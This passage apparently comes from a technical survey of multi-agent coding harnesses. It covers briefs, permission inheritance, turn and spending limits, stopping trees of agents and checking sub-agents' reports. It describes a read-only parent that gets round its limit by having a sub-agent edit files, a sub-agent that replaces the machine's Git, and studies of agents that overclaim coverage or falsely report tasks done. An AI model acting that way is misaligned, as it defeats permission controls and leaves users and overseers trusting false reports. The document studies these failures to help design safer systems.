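The child can also use Opus's list of questions to judge roughly when it has finished. Gu and Lin shortened this brief for publication, so the original may have included more. A better version would tell the child to trace one module from the loading command to the cache and check its answers against that trace. It would also tell the child to stop once it has answered every question, or after 20 tool calls, and to list anything it couldn't find. Without that last instruction, a child with a word limit may leave out the questions it failed to answer.

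In a later brief for the same job, Opus did include a check. It told the child to see whether each failing test outside the new test files also failed on the original code. This lets the parent separate faults it has introduced from those that were already there.

Opus's briefs averaged about 130 words and Sol's about 45. This doesn't show that longer briefs work better, because Gu and Lin didn't vary length independently of other factors. Sol's short briefs may have been enough because Sol did the coding itself and could check the sub-agents' reports.

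### Decisions that other children can't see

Even a complete brief can include only the information the parent has when writing it. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, based its main objection to sub-agents on this limit. Yan (June 2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that every action an agent takes involves small unstated decisions, such as those about style or unusual cases, and that agents working in parallel will make conflicting decisions.

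jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares the loss of information between agents to a game of telephone and uses a copy of the video game Flappy Bird as an example. Suppose one child draws the scenery and another draws the bird. Each has to pick a visual style, and neither sees what the other picked. The parent may get back two good pieces of work that don't belong in the same game.

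Passing on the full history only partly solves this. Two forks start with the same past decisions, but neither sees what the other decides afterwards. The parent can make the shared decisions first and put them in every brief. In the `seqtk` run, the parent did this by writing the common parts of the program before it delegated. But the parent has to foresee which decisions the children will share. In the `lua` run, no agent foresaw that two libraries would need a record from the core.

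A simpler approach is to let children read in parallel but not write. OpenAI recommends parallel agents for exploring code, running tests and summarising, and advises more care when several agents edit at once. A child that only reads can still misunderstand its job, but it can't write code that conflicts with another child's.

Cognition's position has moved in this direction. In *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*, Yan (2026) still objects to agents writing in parallel, but describes arrangements Cognition now uses in which one agent writes and others advise it. One of these arrangements needs a lot of shared context, while another needs little.

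The first is code review. Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, about 58% of them severe. Yan reports that this works best when the reviewer knows nothing about the earlier conversation. A fresh reviewer has a short context, and it may question an insecure design that the coding agent accepted because the user asked for it. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the conversation, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Soldani warns that a casually created sub-agent may inherit the conversation it was supposed to audit. Since Claude Code can now start forks by default, a user who wants an independent review should explicitly ask for a fresh child.

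The other arrangement is a "smart friend", a stronger model that a cheaper one consults when it gets stuck. Yan recommends passing on the full history, because the weaker model may not know which parts matter. For the same reason, a broad question such as "what should I do?" works better than a narrow one. If the answer depends on a file that the weaker model never opened, the stronger one should tell it to read the file and ask again, instead of guessing. Cognition has used this arrangement successfully with pairs of strong models, but it worked poorly with SWE-1.5, its own smaller model, which was bad at recognising when it needed help. A consultation also costs more than a fork, because a different model can't reuse the parent's cache. Reading 100,000 tokens once on Fable 5.2 costs 80 cents.

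Cognition also lets a manager Devin divide a large job among child Devins, which is closer to what Yan originally warned against. Yan reports that managers left out information they wrongly assumed the children had, and that children didn't pass on discoveries that other children needed. Managers also gave overly detailed instructions about code they hadn't read. A parent that hasn't read the code should therefore specify the result and leave the method to the child.

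### Letting the child ask for changes

A brief can also become wrong while the child is working, for instance because a website goes down or the user changes the plan. If the parent can respond only when the child finishes, it will usually respond late. If a child takes 50 steps and the problem appears at a random point, the chance that the child finishes within the next five steps is 5/50, or 10%. Feng and colleagues prove more generally that if children run for at least *H* steps, the chance that the parent can respond within *d* steps of a problem is at most *d*/*H*.

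Codex and Claude Code let a parent redirect a running child, but the parent must first notice that something is wrong. In POrchestra, Feng and colleagues' system, the child can pause at any step and request a change. Its message describes its progress, the requested change and the tool output that supports the request. It can ask for a different goal, more context, other tools or more steps. The parent then revises the child's set-up or stops it. If the child continues, it keeps everything it has learned so far, and the change appears in its history like the result of any other action.

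Feng and colleagues compared POrchestra with seven other systems. The table shows the best score among those seven, followed by POrchestra's.

| Child's model | GAIA | GAIA2 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.6 → 71.5 | 39.8 → 47.7 | 70 → 71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.4 → 78.2 | 46.9 → 53.9 | 76 → 77 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.2 → 77.6 | 44.5 → 55.5 | 78 → 79 |

The gains are largest on GAIA2, where events during a task, such as a reply to an email, can change what the agent has to do. Requests for changes should help most there. The parent ran on Gemini 3 Flash in every row, so some of the lead over single agents in the DeepSeek rows could come from adding a second model. The Gemini row has no second model and still shows a gain of seven points on GAIA2.

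In a separate test, Feng and colleagues took tools away from children at random moments. POrchestra recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. They also had the parent check on its children at fixed intervals. Frequent checks helped when tasks changed, but they added overhead and could interrupt children that were doing fine, which lowered overall success.

A child's requests for more information help only if the child notices a problem. In the invoice example, a child that hadn't been told about Tokyo would have no reason to make a request.

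Feng and colleagues also use the children's messages to train the parent. A request for a clearer goal is more specific evidence about the parent's decisions than a wrong final answer. After each message, a model judges whether the parent's earlier decision caused the trouble. An unclear goal counts against the parent, but a user's change of mind doesn't. If the parent was at fault, the model writes a hint about what it should have done. Training then makes the parent's decisions without the hint more like the ones it would make with the hint. It minimises

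*L* = *L*(outcome) + *λ* × *L*(hints)

where the outcome part makes decisions from successful runs more likely, and *λ* sets the weight of the hints.

They tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, as the parent.

| Training | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 29.7% |
| Imitating expert runs | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Imitation, then outcomes only | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Imitation, then outcomes and hints | 77.9% | 49.2% |

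Most of the improvement on GAIA2 came from imitating expert runs. The hints added 3.1 points there and 1.8 on GAIA.

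## Setting permissions, limits and stopping rules

A parent agent can tell a sub-agent to leave the production database alone, but the instruction can't block access. Soldani separates four layers of control over an agent: instructions, permission rules, a sandbox, and isolation by the operating system. Software enforces the last three. When a parent starts a sub-agent, the harness must set what those three layers allow it to do.

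### What a child may do

A parent agent with read-only access can get around that limit if it can start a child that is allowed to edit files. An earlier version of OpenCode had this flaw. A parent in plan mode couldn't edit anything, but its sub-agents ran with their own default permissions, so the parent could ask one of them to edit a file. In one case, the model's reasoning explicitly described this loophole.

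Hermes gives a child only tools that its parent also has, so the child in the example gets no editing tool. According to Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, Hermes also withholds some of the parent's tools, including those for questioning the user, writing to shared memory, sending messages to other platforms and scheduling jobs. A user can get around the rule only by setting up children to run under a different Hermes profile, in which case they use that profile's credentials and command-line policy.

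OpenCode passes on prohibitions instead. In the July code, Barbaste and colleagues found that a child inherits the parent's "deny" rules and its rules about folders outside the project, but nothing else. If the user made the parent read-only by denying edits, the child can't edit either. Let *D* be the actions that the child's definition allows, *P* the actions open to the parent, and *X* the actions that a rule explicitly denies the parent. Leaving aside the extra tools that Hermes withholds and OpenCode's folder rules, the child may then do

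Hermes: *D* ∩ *P*

OpenCode: *D* − *X*

Hermes and OpenCode differ when the parent lacks a tool but has no rule against using it. If the parent has no database tool, for example, a Hermes child can't query the database, but an OpenCode child can if its definition includes the tool. OpenCode's approach makes it easier to build specialists, but the user has to think of every prohibition in advance.

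OpenCode's documentation makes it less certain that a sub-agent inherits its parent's prohibitions. It states that a custom sub-agent "uses its own permissions, not a subset of its parent's permissions". This is compatible with inheriting prohibitions, but read literally, it would let the child in the example edit files. It's safer to deny editing in the child's own definition, as the documentation does for a sample code reviewer.

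Codex applies the parent's sandbox to its sub-agents. A sub-agent may still have an editing tool or a command line, but the operating system blocks any write the sandbox forbids. Codex also keeps the project's `.codex` folder read-only, even when an agent can write to the files around it. That folder holds the project's sub-agent definitions, so a sub-agent can't loosen the permissions in its own definition.

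In the example, the child's permissions depend on how the user made the Codex parent read-only. If the user changed the setting during the session, Codex applies that choice to the child even if the child's definition file differs. If the parent's setting came from a configuration file, a child whose definition names its own sandbox mode apparently gets that mode, because it inherits the parent's only when the definition leaves the field out. The override can also loosen restrictions. If a user starts Codex with `--yolo`, which turns off approvals and the sandbox, a reviewer sub-agent also runs without them, even if its definition file marks it as read-only.

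In Claude Code's coordinator mode, every worker gets the same 16 tools, whatever its parent is doing. These include tools for editing and writing files and two command lines, so a permission rule is needed to stop a worker from writing. Anthropic's built-in sub-agents inherit such rules from the parent's conversation, so a child can have an editing tool and still be unable to use it. The workers have no tool for starting agents, so they can't start sub-agents of their own.

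Users should also check which tools an inheritance rule covers. AgentScope, a framework for building agents, lets a developer list the tools that a sub-agent may take from its parent, but the list doesn't affect tools that the sub-agent registers for itself.

### When nobody can answer the child

Many permission rules require the harness to ask the user before allowing an action. If the sub-agent is running in the background, the user may be away or looking at something else when the request appears.

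In an interactive Codex session, a request from a background child appears on the user's screen with the name of its thread, and the user can open that thread before deciding. If Codex is running without a user, the action fails and OpenAI sends the error to the parent. OpenCode rejects all such requests when it runs unattended. In the Claude Code source that Barbaste and colleagues read, background children and forks go through fixed rules and then a model that classifies the action. If the action still needs a person's approval, the harness refuses it. (Agents in Claude Code's newer dynamic workflows can pause to ask, so the answer depends on how the child started.)

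Refusing is the right default, but it can waste a lot of work. A sub-agent might spend an hour on a migration and then fail at a command that the user would have approved in a second. Users can reduce this problem by approving narrow sets of commands beforehand. A Codex rule that allows `git status` can include examples of commands it should match and commands it shouldn't, such as `git push`. Codex tests the examples when it loads the file, so it can catch an overly broad rule before any agent relies on it. In OpenCode, choosing "always allow" for a commit covers `git commit` with any arguments but not other Git commands.

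Codex can also have a second model, called Guardian, decide whether to allow an action that would otherwise need the user's approval. This lets work continue unattended, but it relies on one model to approve another's actions. If Guardian times out or returns a malformed answer, Codex blocks the action.

A refusal given to one agent doesn't necessarily bind the others. Claude Code keeps a separate record of decisions and refusals for each background agent, so if it refuses one child's request to delete a folder, a sibling or the parent can still try to delete it. The records are separate because the harness goes back to prompting the user after a certain number of refusals. With a shared count, one child's repeated refusals could trigger this for all the agents.

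In Mistral Vibe, sub-agents inherit the parent's store of permissions, so an "always allow" that the user gave the parent presumably covers them too. A user who wants a refusal to apply to every agent can make it a rule, but would need to check that sub-agents inherit rules of that kind.

### Limits on depth and number

If every agent starts *b* children and delegation goes *d* levels deep, the total number of agents, including the main one, is

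*N* = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ = (*b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(*b* − 1)

If each parent agent has three children, a tree of depth one has 4 agents in total, a tree of depth two has 13, and a tree of depth three has 40. Nous Research cites the 27 agents at the bottom level of the depth-three tree when it warns its users about cost. With ten children each, Hermes's default maximum, the totals are 11, 111 and 1,111.

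Hermes therefore allows only one level of delegation by default, as did Codex in OpenAI's June settings. Deeper delegation also lowered scores in Yuan and colleagues' tests, so most users have little reason to change the default. For a Hermes child to delegate further, the user has to raise the maximum depth and the parent has to start the child as an "orchestrator". Other children don't get the delegation tool.

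AgentScope limits nested delegation in two ways. Its built-in sub-agents, and any that a developer declares in the normal way, never receive the tools for starting other sub-agents. The spawning tool also has a maximum depth of three, which should limit nesting by agents that a developer has added in another way.

A limit on how many agents can run at once may apply to each parent or to the whole tree. Hermes applies it to each parent, so the total can reach 1,111. Codex limits the total number of open threads, to six by default in June, so deeper delegation can't raise the number running at once above that limit. But agents can still start new children as old ones close. OpenAI warns that the limit doesn't remove the cost of deeper delegation, because a broad instruction to delegate can start repeated rounds of children.

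If a Hermes parent requests more children than the limit allows, the harness returns an error. If the harness instead started the first ten and dropped the rest, the parent might treat the shortened batch as complete.

Hermes has a stricter limit of two sub-agents in total for one-shot runs, where the user asks a single question from the command line. Nous Research found that in benchmark runs of this kind, most sub-agents independently reviewed the main agent's work, and each had to reread the project from the beginning.

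### Making a child keep some of the work

A depth limit also stops useful delegation at lower levels. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) propose a guard that they argue makes such a limit unnecessary. LCM is a memory system for agents, which they built into a coding agent called Volt. The guard is meant to prevent an agent from handing its whole task to a child, which hands it to another child, and so on, without any agent doing the work.

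When a sub-agent wants to start another sub-agent, it must state which part of its job it is handing over and which part it will do itself. If it can't name a part it is keeping, the harness rejects the call and returns an instruction to do the work itself. For example, a sub-agent assigned to repair a shop's checkout tests may have another find out which payment tests fail while it does the repairs, but it may not hand over the whole repair job.

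The guard doesn't apply to the main agent, which has no parent, or to read-only explorers, which can't start children anyway. It also doesn't apply when an agent splits its job among several children working in parallel.

Ehrlich and Blackman reason that the chain of delegation has to end because each level must have strictly less to do than the one above. This works if the job comes in countable pieces. If there are twelve files to fix and every agent keeps at least one, the chain can't have more than twelve agents. But an agent declares its share in ordinary language, so it could keep only "checking the result" and pass on the rest, and the next agent could do the same. Even if every agent keeps a real share, the job can shrink very slowly. If each agent kept 1% of what it received, about 37% of the job (0.99¹⁰⁰) would remain after a hundred levels.

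The exception for parallel work matters more in practice. A tree of 40 agents grows because agents split jobs among several children, which the guard allows. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, but they tested only on a benchmark of questions about long texts. The guard prevents pointless chains with little overhead, but it doesn't replace a limit on the number of agents or on spending.

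### Turns, time and money

Each sub-agent also needs its own limits. Gemini CLI limits its general-purpose sub-agent to 20 turns and ten minutes. Hermes allows 250 turns and, by default, sets no time limit.

Hermes used to limit each sub-agent to five minutes, and later ten. Nous Research removed the limit because it kept stopping sub-agents that were making steady progress, such as those doing a long code review. Hermes now checks for activity: a new call to the model, a change of tool, or text arriving from the provider. If there is none for 450 seconds, or for 1,200 seconds while a tool is running, Hermes interrupts the sub-agent. A background sub-agent then has two minutes to return whatever it has. If it doesn't, Hermes reports it as stalled and gives its slot to other work.

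This catches a child that has frozen but not one that keeps running the same failing command, because that child still looks active. Harnesses have separate checks for such loops. Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool calls. OpenCode requests permission to continue after three in a row, and an unattended run automatically rejects the request. Hermes warns the model after two identical failures and can stop it after eight, but in the July version that Barbaste and colleagues examined, the stop was off by default, so the 250-turn limit may be the only thing that ends such a loop.

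When each child has its own limit, the total they can use grows with the number of children. A batch of ten Hermes children can take 2,500 turns. If each turn sends 50,000 tokens on average, the batch reads 125 million tokens, and the parent can then start another batch. Codex can give an agent a token budget, remind it how much is left, and end its turn when the budget runs out. But each budget covers only one thread, so six threads can have six budgets. A user who wants to cap the bill needs a limit that covers the whole tree.

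A child that hits a limit should still return what it has found. When a Hermes agent runs out of turns, the harness allows it one last call to summarise its work. The result is marked as truncated, so the parent can tell that the child had to stop before finishing. If a user sets a time limit, Hermes counts only inactive time towards it and warns the child when about 80% of the limit has passed. The sub-agents in the `seqtk` run had no chance to report what they had found, and most of their work never reached the parent.

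### Stopping the whole tree

Claude Code links each child's stop signal to its parent's, so stopping the parent also stops its children. Stopping a child leaves the parent running, and the parent can continue with the results from its other children. Hermes also passes a stop from parent to child. If a child has workers of its own, Hermes interrupts them first and adds their partial results to the child's. Every stopped child returns the last text it produced, labelled as interrupted.

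Users may be wrong about which actions stop a sub-agent. In Hermes, a parent's background children keep running if the user sends the parent another message, closes the desktop app or loses the connection. The `/stop` command cancels them, as does closing or resetting the session. When a child finishes, Hermes also ends any builds or servers that the child started. The child can transfer up to three of these processes to its parent if they need to continue.

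Stopping a sub-agent can take a while. When a Hermes parent stops a child, the child finishes its current step before halting. AgentScope can spread tasks over several machines, so it writes a cancellation request to a stored record, which the machine running the task checks from time to time. If that machine has failed, a separate process eventually detects that it has stopped communicating and marks the task as failed. This process doesn't check tasks that run on a remote service.

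A harness can't undo an email, so if the user stops a child halfway through writing to 200 customers, the parent has to find out who has already received a message before anyone tries again. A crash leaves the same uncertainty. When Hermes restarts, it records any child that was still running as "unknown" and doesn't resume it, because it can't confirm which of the child's actions took effect.

### Whose instruction a grandchild follows

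Suppose a user asks a parent agent to tidy up a project. The parent asks a child to remove unused files, and the child asks a grandchild to delete a folder called `archive`, which the user wanted to keep. The grandchild followed its brief, the child made a reasonable guess, and the parent never mentioned the folder.

The grandchild had no good way to tell that the instruction came from another model's guess. Some harnesses make this harder by presenting a parent's words as the user's. For example, when a Hermes parent sends a correction to a running child, it appears to the child as a user message. Mistral Vibe's main prompt ranks instructions in seven levels, from critical rules and the user's requests down to material from outside sources, but has no level for a parent agent. Including the user's original request in every brief would at least let a grandchild detect that the user had not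 asked for a deletion.

Shared credentials can also hide the chain of delegation from outsiders. In Hermes, child agents use the parent's keys to call the model provider, so the provider can't tell from the key which agent made a call. AgentScope passes the user's identity to each child but gives the child a new session number, so a log that records both can show which user the work was for and which agent did it. Inherited memory can also carry hostile instructions from one agent to the next, which is another reason to record where each instruction came from.

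Claude Code can export its permission decisions and other events. Soldani notes that each event carries the identifier of the prompt that led to it, so an organisation that turns on the export can gather all the events that followed from one request. To explain why the folder was deleted, it would also need to know which agent started which, the exact brief at each step, and each sub-agent's permissions. The log should also record whether a person, a fixed rule or a model such as Guardian approved the deletion.

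High-assurance auditing was rare among the 70 projects in Hu's survey, though some isolation of agents was common. Hermes writes a readable log for each sub-agent, including its tool calls and results, but deletes logs more than seven days old when it starts new work. The newer version of Codex records which agent started which, but it encrypts the sub-agents' briefs.

The power to intervene also needs clear limits. In Nous Research's Hermes, a parent can list, redirect and stop only agents in its own part of the tree. Hermes accepts outside corrections only from the session that started the child, so knowing the child's identifier isn't enough. If a correction arrives after the child has written its final answer, Hermes notifies the parent that the child didn't read it.

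Taking back a permission is harder than stopping an agent. Codex copies the user's latest sandbox and approval choices when it starts a child, so tightening them later may not affect children already running. It's safer to stop those children and start new ones. Soldani points out that individual users can switch off any policy that isn't centrally managed, and advises organisations to decide who is accountable for an agent's actions before adopting the tool. For the `archive` folder, the obvious candidates are the user who made the request and whoever allowed agents to delete files without asking.

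## Joining the children's work and checking their reports

A child may open fifty files, run twenty commands and abandon two wrong ideas before it finishes. Most harnesses then give the parent a report of a few sentences. This keeps the parent's context short, but the parent has to decide what to do with the work without seeing most of the evidence.

### What the parent gets back

Barbaste and colleagues found in OpenCode's source code that the parent receives only the text of the child's last message. Hermes also returns just a summary. The child can include doubts and warnings in free text, but the parent can't see a failed command or skipped file that the child left out.

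An agent can also drop a sub-agent's doubts when it reports to the user. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was trying to find out why an app played no sound. A sub-agent suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The main agent then told the user as an established fact that this component's output carried no audio, although none of its observations had isolated the component.

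A program can combine children's results more easily when they share a fixed format. Codex's tool for starting one child per table row made every result fit the same schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields. However, the parent doesn't receive information that has no field. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), a follow-up model call reduces each child's output to the bare answer, such as "spam". If a child wrote that an email was probably spam but that it couldn't open the attachment, the parent would still get only "spam". Adding a field for anything the child couldn't check would preserve the warning and use a few more tokens.

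Some harnesses stream events from the child as they happen. OpenClaw, for example, streams text, reasoning and tool calls. This hides the least, but putting the whole stream in the parent's context brings back the clutter that delegation was supposed to keep out. It's better to store the stream outside the context and consult it when a question arises. OpenHands does something similar, returning a summary and keeping each child's full record in a tree of conversations.

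Delegent's search sub-agents return an answer, quoted evidence with sources, and a confidence level. Before the parent reads this report, Gu and Lin have the harness look up each quotation in the cited document and note whether the exact words are there. This check catches invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the answer.

The parent also needs to know how the child ended. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that the parent's session show a child's result, its cost, and any failure or stop. To test this, it suggests starting two children, stopping the parent, and confirming that no child process is still running and that each result names who stopped it. Even when a child is accurately labelled "completed", its output may be wrong. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) points out that orchestration software confirms only that an agent followed the protocol and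 reached a declared end state.

### Waiting for all the children or taking results as they arrive

A main agent that waits for a whole batch of children can run out of time to use their reports. In the `seqtk` run, Kimi Code's main agent waited for all 20 children until its 40 minutes ran out. According to Li and colleagues, the child working on the `listhet` command reported back at 22.3 minutes and the one working on `split` at 26.7, but the main agent made no further tool calls. The submitted program compiled, but it printed "unrecognized command" when the official tests ran `seq -Q 64`.

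The first finished command was therefore available almost 18 minutes before the end. If the parent had tested it at once, it might have found a fault in the commands' shared code early enough for the other children to adapt. The parent could also have stopped waiting at, say, 32 minutes, gathered the saved files and written `seq` itself.

Waiting for all the children makes sense when their results are only useful together, as when three children each assess a different database library. A parent that acts on the first report may commit to a choice before a later report contradicts it. Handling reports separately also costs more, because each arrival can trigger a new model call that resends the parent's context. With a context of 100,000 tokens, 20 arrivals mean reading two million tokens, compared with 100,000 for one combined report, although caching lowers the price of most of those tokens.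 Setting a deadline for the batch gives most of the benefits of both waiting and handling reports as they arrive, as long as the harness returns whatever exists when time runs out.

The time left for joining the sub-agents' work differs widely between products. In the median Codex run with sub-agents, the last sub-agent finished 83.3% of the way through, so the main agent had a sixth of the run to combine and check the work. The figure was 93.6% for Kimi Code and 100% for Claude Code. Claude Code's scripts often use further sub-agents for review, so the work may have been checked before the last sub-agent finished.

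### Shared files and separate copies

If all the agents write to one folder, the parent has nothing to merge, but one agent can overwrite another's work without noticing. In one Codex run, the main agent wrote and compiled a Rust version of part of a geometry library called Clipper. A child later replaced the main file with one that arranged the modules differently. The main agent discovered the change and reconciled the two versions, after which the final program passed its test.

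Each child can instead work in its own copy of the project. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, can create these copies, called worktrees, on separate branches. The workers in Claude Code's coordinator mode have tools for entering and leaving worktrees. When the parent merges two branches, Git reports a conflict if both changed the same lines, so one agent's changes don't silently overwrite the other's.

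But Git only compares text. In a Kimi Code run, one child wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". Because they worked on different files, Git would have merged their work without reporting a conflict. The first combined test run had nine failures. To prevent this, the parent has to write the same interface into both briefs before the children start.

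Sub-agents in separate worktrees also still share the rest of the computer. In a Claude Code run, a sub-agent replaced the machine's copy of Git, so later checks used the altered version. Preventing that requires a container or virtual machine for each sub-agent.

### How joint work goes wrong

Li and colleagues read all 1,062 of their runs with sub-agents enabled and compared each with the same product's run on the same task without sub-agents. Two annotators labelled each run independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team found 804 instances of coordination problems in 650 runs and sorted them into 28 patterns, 13 subcategories and four categories.

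| Category | Instances | Example | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task orchestration: the main agent divides the work badly | 229 (28.5%) | Kimi Code gave five children parts of a library called `verifiers` but gave nobody the core module | A child reports that missing classes prevent a full test, and the package passes no tests |
| Execution governance: the main agent manages running children badly | 233 (29.0%) | Claude Code had finished a job but started a ten-minute wait for a leftover child near the deadline | The run ends without a final answer, although the program passes all 39 tests |
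| Global context: agents lack information that others have | 75 (9.3%) | Claude Code kept restarting a stalled design job with the same brief | Each replacement rereads the same files, and the deadline arrives with no program written |
| Shared state and merging: agents disturb one another's files | 267 (33.2%) | Two children each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder | A child tests files that it didn't create |

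Three of the 28 patterns account for half of all instances. In 154 instances, the main agent started so much parallel work that it used up the budget. In 128, a child had to stop before it finished, and in 120, an agent overwrote the file meant for the user. A builder can address all three with ordinary code that caps the number of children, tells each one the real deadline, and lets only one agent write to the final location.

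An agent can also assign parallel work to the wrong part of a job. When Kimi Code had to rebuild `tailspin`, a program that highlights log files, it sent 17 children to study the original's behaviour and none to write the replacement. The main agent waited for their reports, and time ran out while it was still planning. The result passed 0 of 785 tests.

The counts don't measure how often these problems caused a failure, since several published examples passed all their tests. The 40-minute limit on some tasks probably inflated the counts for the two most common patterns. Without a deadline, a team might see fewer children cut short but just as many overwritten files.

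### When parallel work helped

Li and colleagues also examined 131 pairs of runs in which the one with sub-agents scored higher, or finished much sooner without scoring lower. They chose these pairs for their good outcomes, so the pairs suggest how sub-agents can help but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

In some cases, the children did complementary work and the main agent combined it. To rebuild `justext`, which extracts the main text from web pages, Kimi Code's main agent wrote the central algorithm while eight children handled supporting files and checks. The versions built with and without sub-agents both passed every test, but the one with sub-agents took 468 seconds instead of 734.

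In other cases, agents attempted the same job separately and the main agent chose or combined the results. Codex's main agent and a child each rebuilt the environment for a programming game called Halite. The child reproduced the maps better, while the main agent handled the communication protocol better. Their combined version passed 292 of 391 tests. The single agent used for comparison passed none because its program didn't compile, so the comparison overstates the benefit of combining attempts.

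Sub-agents also caught mistakes in time to fix them. During a set of security exercises, a Codex child worked out a mathematical requirement for recovering a key from a badly made digital signature. The main agent used it to correct its own more limited method, and the run passed every check, while the single agent failed.

### Whether to believe the report

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sub-agents make an agent's account of its work more accurate. It used five review tasks: planning a software team's next few weeks from 519 documents, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and reviewing three code projects of 100 to 221 files. Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a backup job that failed while reporting success. Everything fitted in the models' context windows, so no agent had to skip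 files for lack of space.

Six models did every task 20 times with instructions to use sub-agents for substantial parts of the work and 20 times with instructions not to use any, giving 600 runs of each kind. The harness records showed what the agents had read. A file counted as covered if any agent had seen at least one line unique to it. A final review counted as misleading if it left at least one file uncovered and either claimed complete coverage or didn't mention the gap.

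The table gives results without sub-agents and then with them. The last column combines the published counts and percentages.

| Model | Lines read | Planted defects reported | Misleading reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.6% → 82.6% | 27.7% → 53.7% | 45 → 48 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% → 98.9% | 69.7% → 95.7% | 21 → 5 of 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.3% → 97.6% | 54.7% → 75.7% | 37 → 22 of 100 |
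| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.6% → 86.8% | 44.7% → 58.7% | 58 → 20 of 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.4% → 72.2% | 41.3% → 51.3% | 70 → 64 of 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% → 86.0% | 61.7% → 82.7% | 45 → 24 of 100 |
| All | 67.0% → 87.3% | 49.9% → 69.6% | 276 → 183 of 600 |

Sub-agents clearly made the reviews more thorough and reduced the share of all reviews that were misleading from 46% to 30.5%. However, Smyth and colleagues emphasise that among incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The overall share fell because far fewer reviews were incomplete with sub-agents (195 instead of 342), but the main agent admitted the gaps in only 12 of those 195, compared with 66 of the 342 without sub-agents.

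A user who receives a review that mentions no gap can't tell whether the review is complete. By these counts, such reviews were incomplete 52% of the time without sub-agents and 31% of the time with them. Even the lower rate is too high to rely on such a review when approving a payments system.

The experiment evaluated only the final review, so we can't tell whether a child misled its parent or the parent misled the user. In documentation quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

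Misreporting is also common in everyday work. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. These were agents' reports to people, so the rate may differ for children reporting to parents. Often the agent had done real work and passed tests. In one session, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed.

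### Checking the change instead of the summary

*Jas* (Hickey, 2026) is a developer's account of using Claude Code to build five versions of a vector drawing program, each on a different platform, in about 120 evening hours. Sub-agents did well on self-contained questions, such as finding every place where the code used a particular name, but badly when the answer depended on a design decision elsewhere in the project.

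One recurring mistake involved SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building interfaces, where code that creates and owns an object labels it differently from code that only receives it. A sub-agent reviewing one file saw the label for a received object and reported it as a bug. The code that owned the object was in another file and had the right label, so the proposed fix would have broken working code. Hickey had Claude Code save a note that future sessions should find the code that creates the object before acting on such a report.

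Hickey concluded from this that sub-agents' summaries "describe intent, not effect", so a developer should check the resulting change. This is one person's experience with models from spring 2026, with no comparison group, but it adds to the overclaiming experiment because here the report described a problem that didn't exist. A parent that checks only claims of success would have missed that error.

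### A procedure for checking delegated work

A parent, or the person responsible for it, has several ways to check a child's work. Each misses things that another can catch.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the tests on the combined files | Tests that the child never ran, or ran before its last edit | Mistakes that the tests share with the code |
| Inspect the change | Work that the child described but didn't do, and edits it didn't mention | Places that the child should have changed but didn't |
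| Sample the sources | Invented quotations and misread documents | Errors outside the sample, and sources the child never found |
| Ask an independent verifier | Misunderstood requirements and specific bugs | Plausible errors; it may also reject correct work |

Rerunning tests is easy and needs no judgement. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions in which agents had checked their own work. In 15 of them, the agent changed the code after its last test, so rerunning the tests would help. In 71 (28.5%), which may include some of those 15, the code and the calculation used to check it shared the same unvalidated assumption or error, so the tests would pass again. *FeatureArc* (2026) likewise reports that passing an agent's own tests is weak evidence that the code will pass hidden tests.

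The parent should therefore add at least one test that the child didn't write. In the invoice example, it could create an order at seven in the morning in Tokyo and check the date. It should base the test on the user's original request, because a test based on the child's summary may repeat the child's misunderstanding. The parent also has to check everything the user will care about. In one Kimi Code run, the main agent compared its program's ordinary output with the original's but didn't compare the error messages, even though it had simplified them.

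Inspecting the change would have exposed a child that claimed to update seven places but updated only six. Inspection is less good at revealing omissions, because a list of edits doesn't show which ones are missing. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to replace text boxes with drop-down menus. It changed one form correctly and reported that all the changes were in place, but the same page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, which still used text boxes. Finding them requires searching for the old text boxes or looking at the page itself.

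For research, the parent can open some of the cited sources. Suppose a report has 40 claims and the sources don't support four of them. Checking five claims at random finds at least one of the four with a probability of

1 − (35 × 34 × 33 × 32)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 43%

and checking 15 raises this to 86%. If only one claim is wrong, five checks find it just one time in eight. Random sampling is thus a decent test of whether a child was careless, but a poor way to find a single important error. Gu and Lin tell their main agent to check a fact itself before its fix depends on it, which directs the effort to where a mistake would do the most damage.

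The harness can check a child's claim to have read every file without sampling, by comparing the list of files with the child's tool calls, as Smyth and colleagues did. In their main experiment, where agents chose whether to delegate, an agent reported 83.2% of planted defects when it or its sub-agents had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't. A gap in the reading is therefore a strong warning, but a complete record doesn't prove that the agent noticed what it read. When given a single faulty proof, some models restated the bad step in its correct form and then approved the proof.

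### How good verifier agents are

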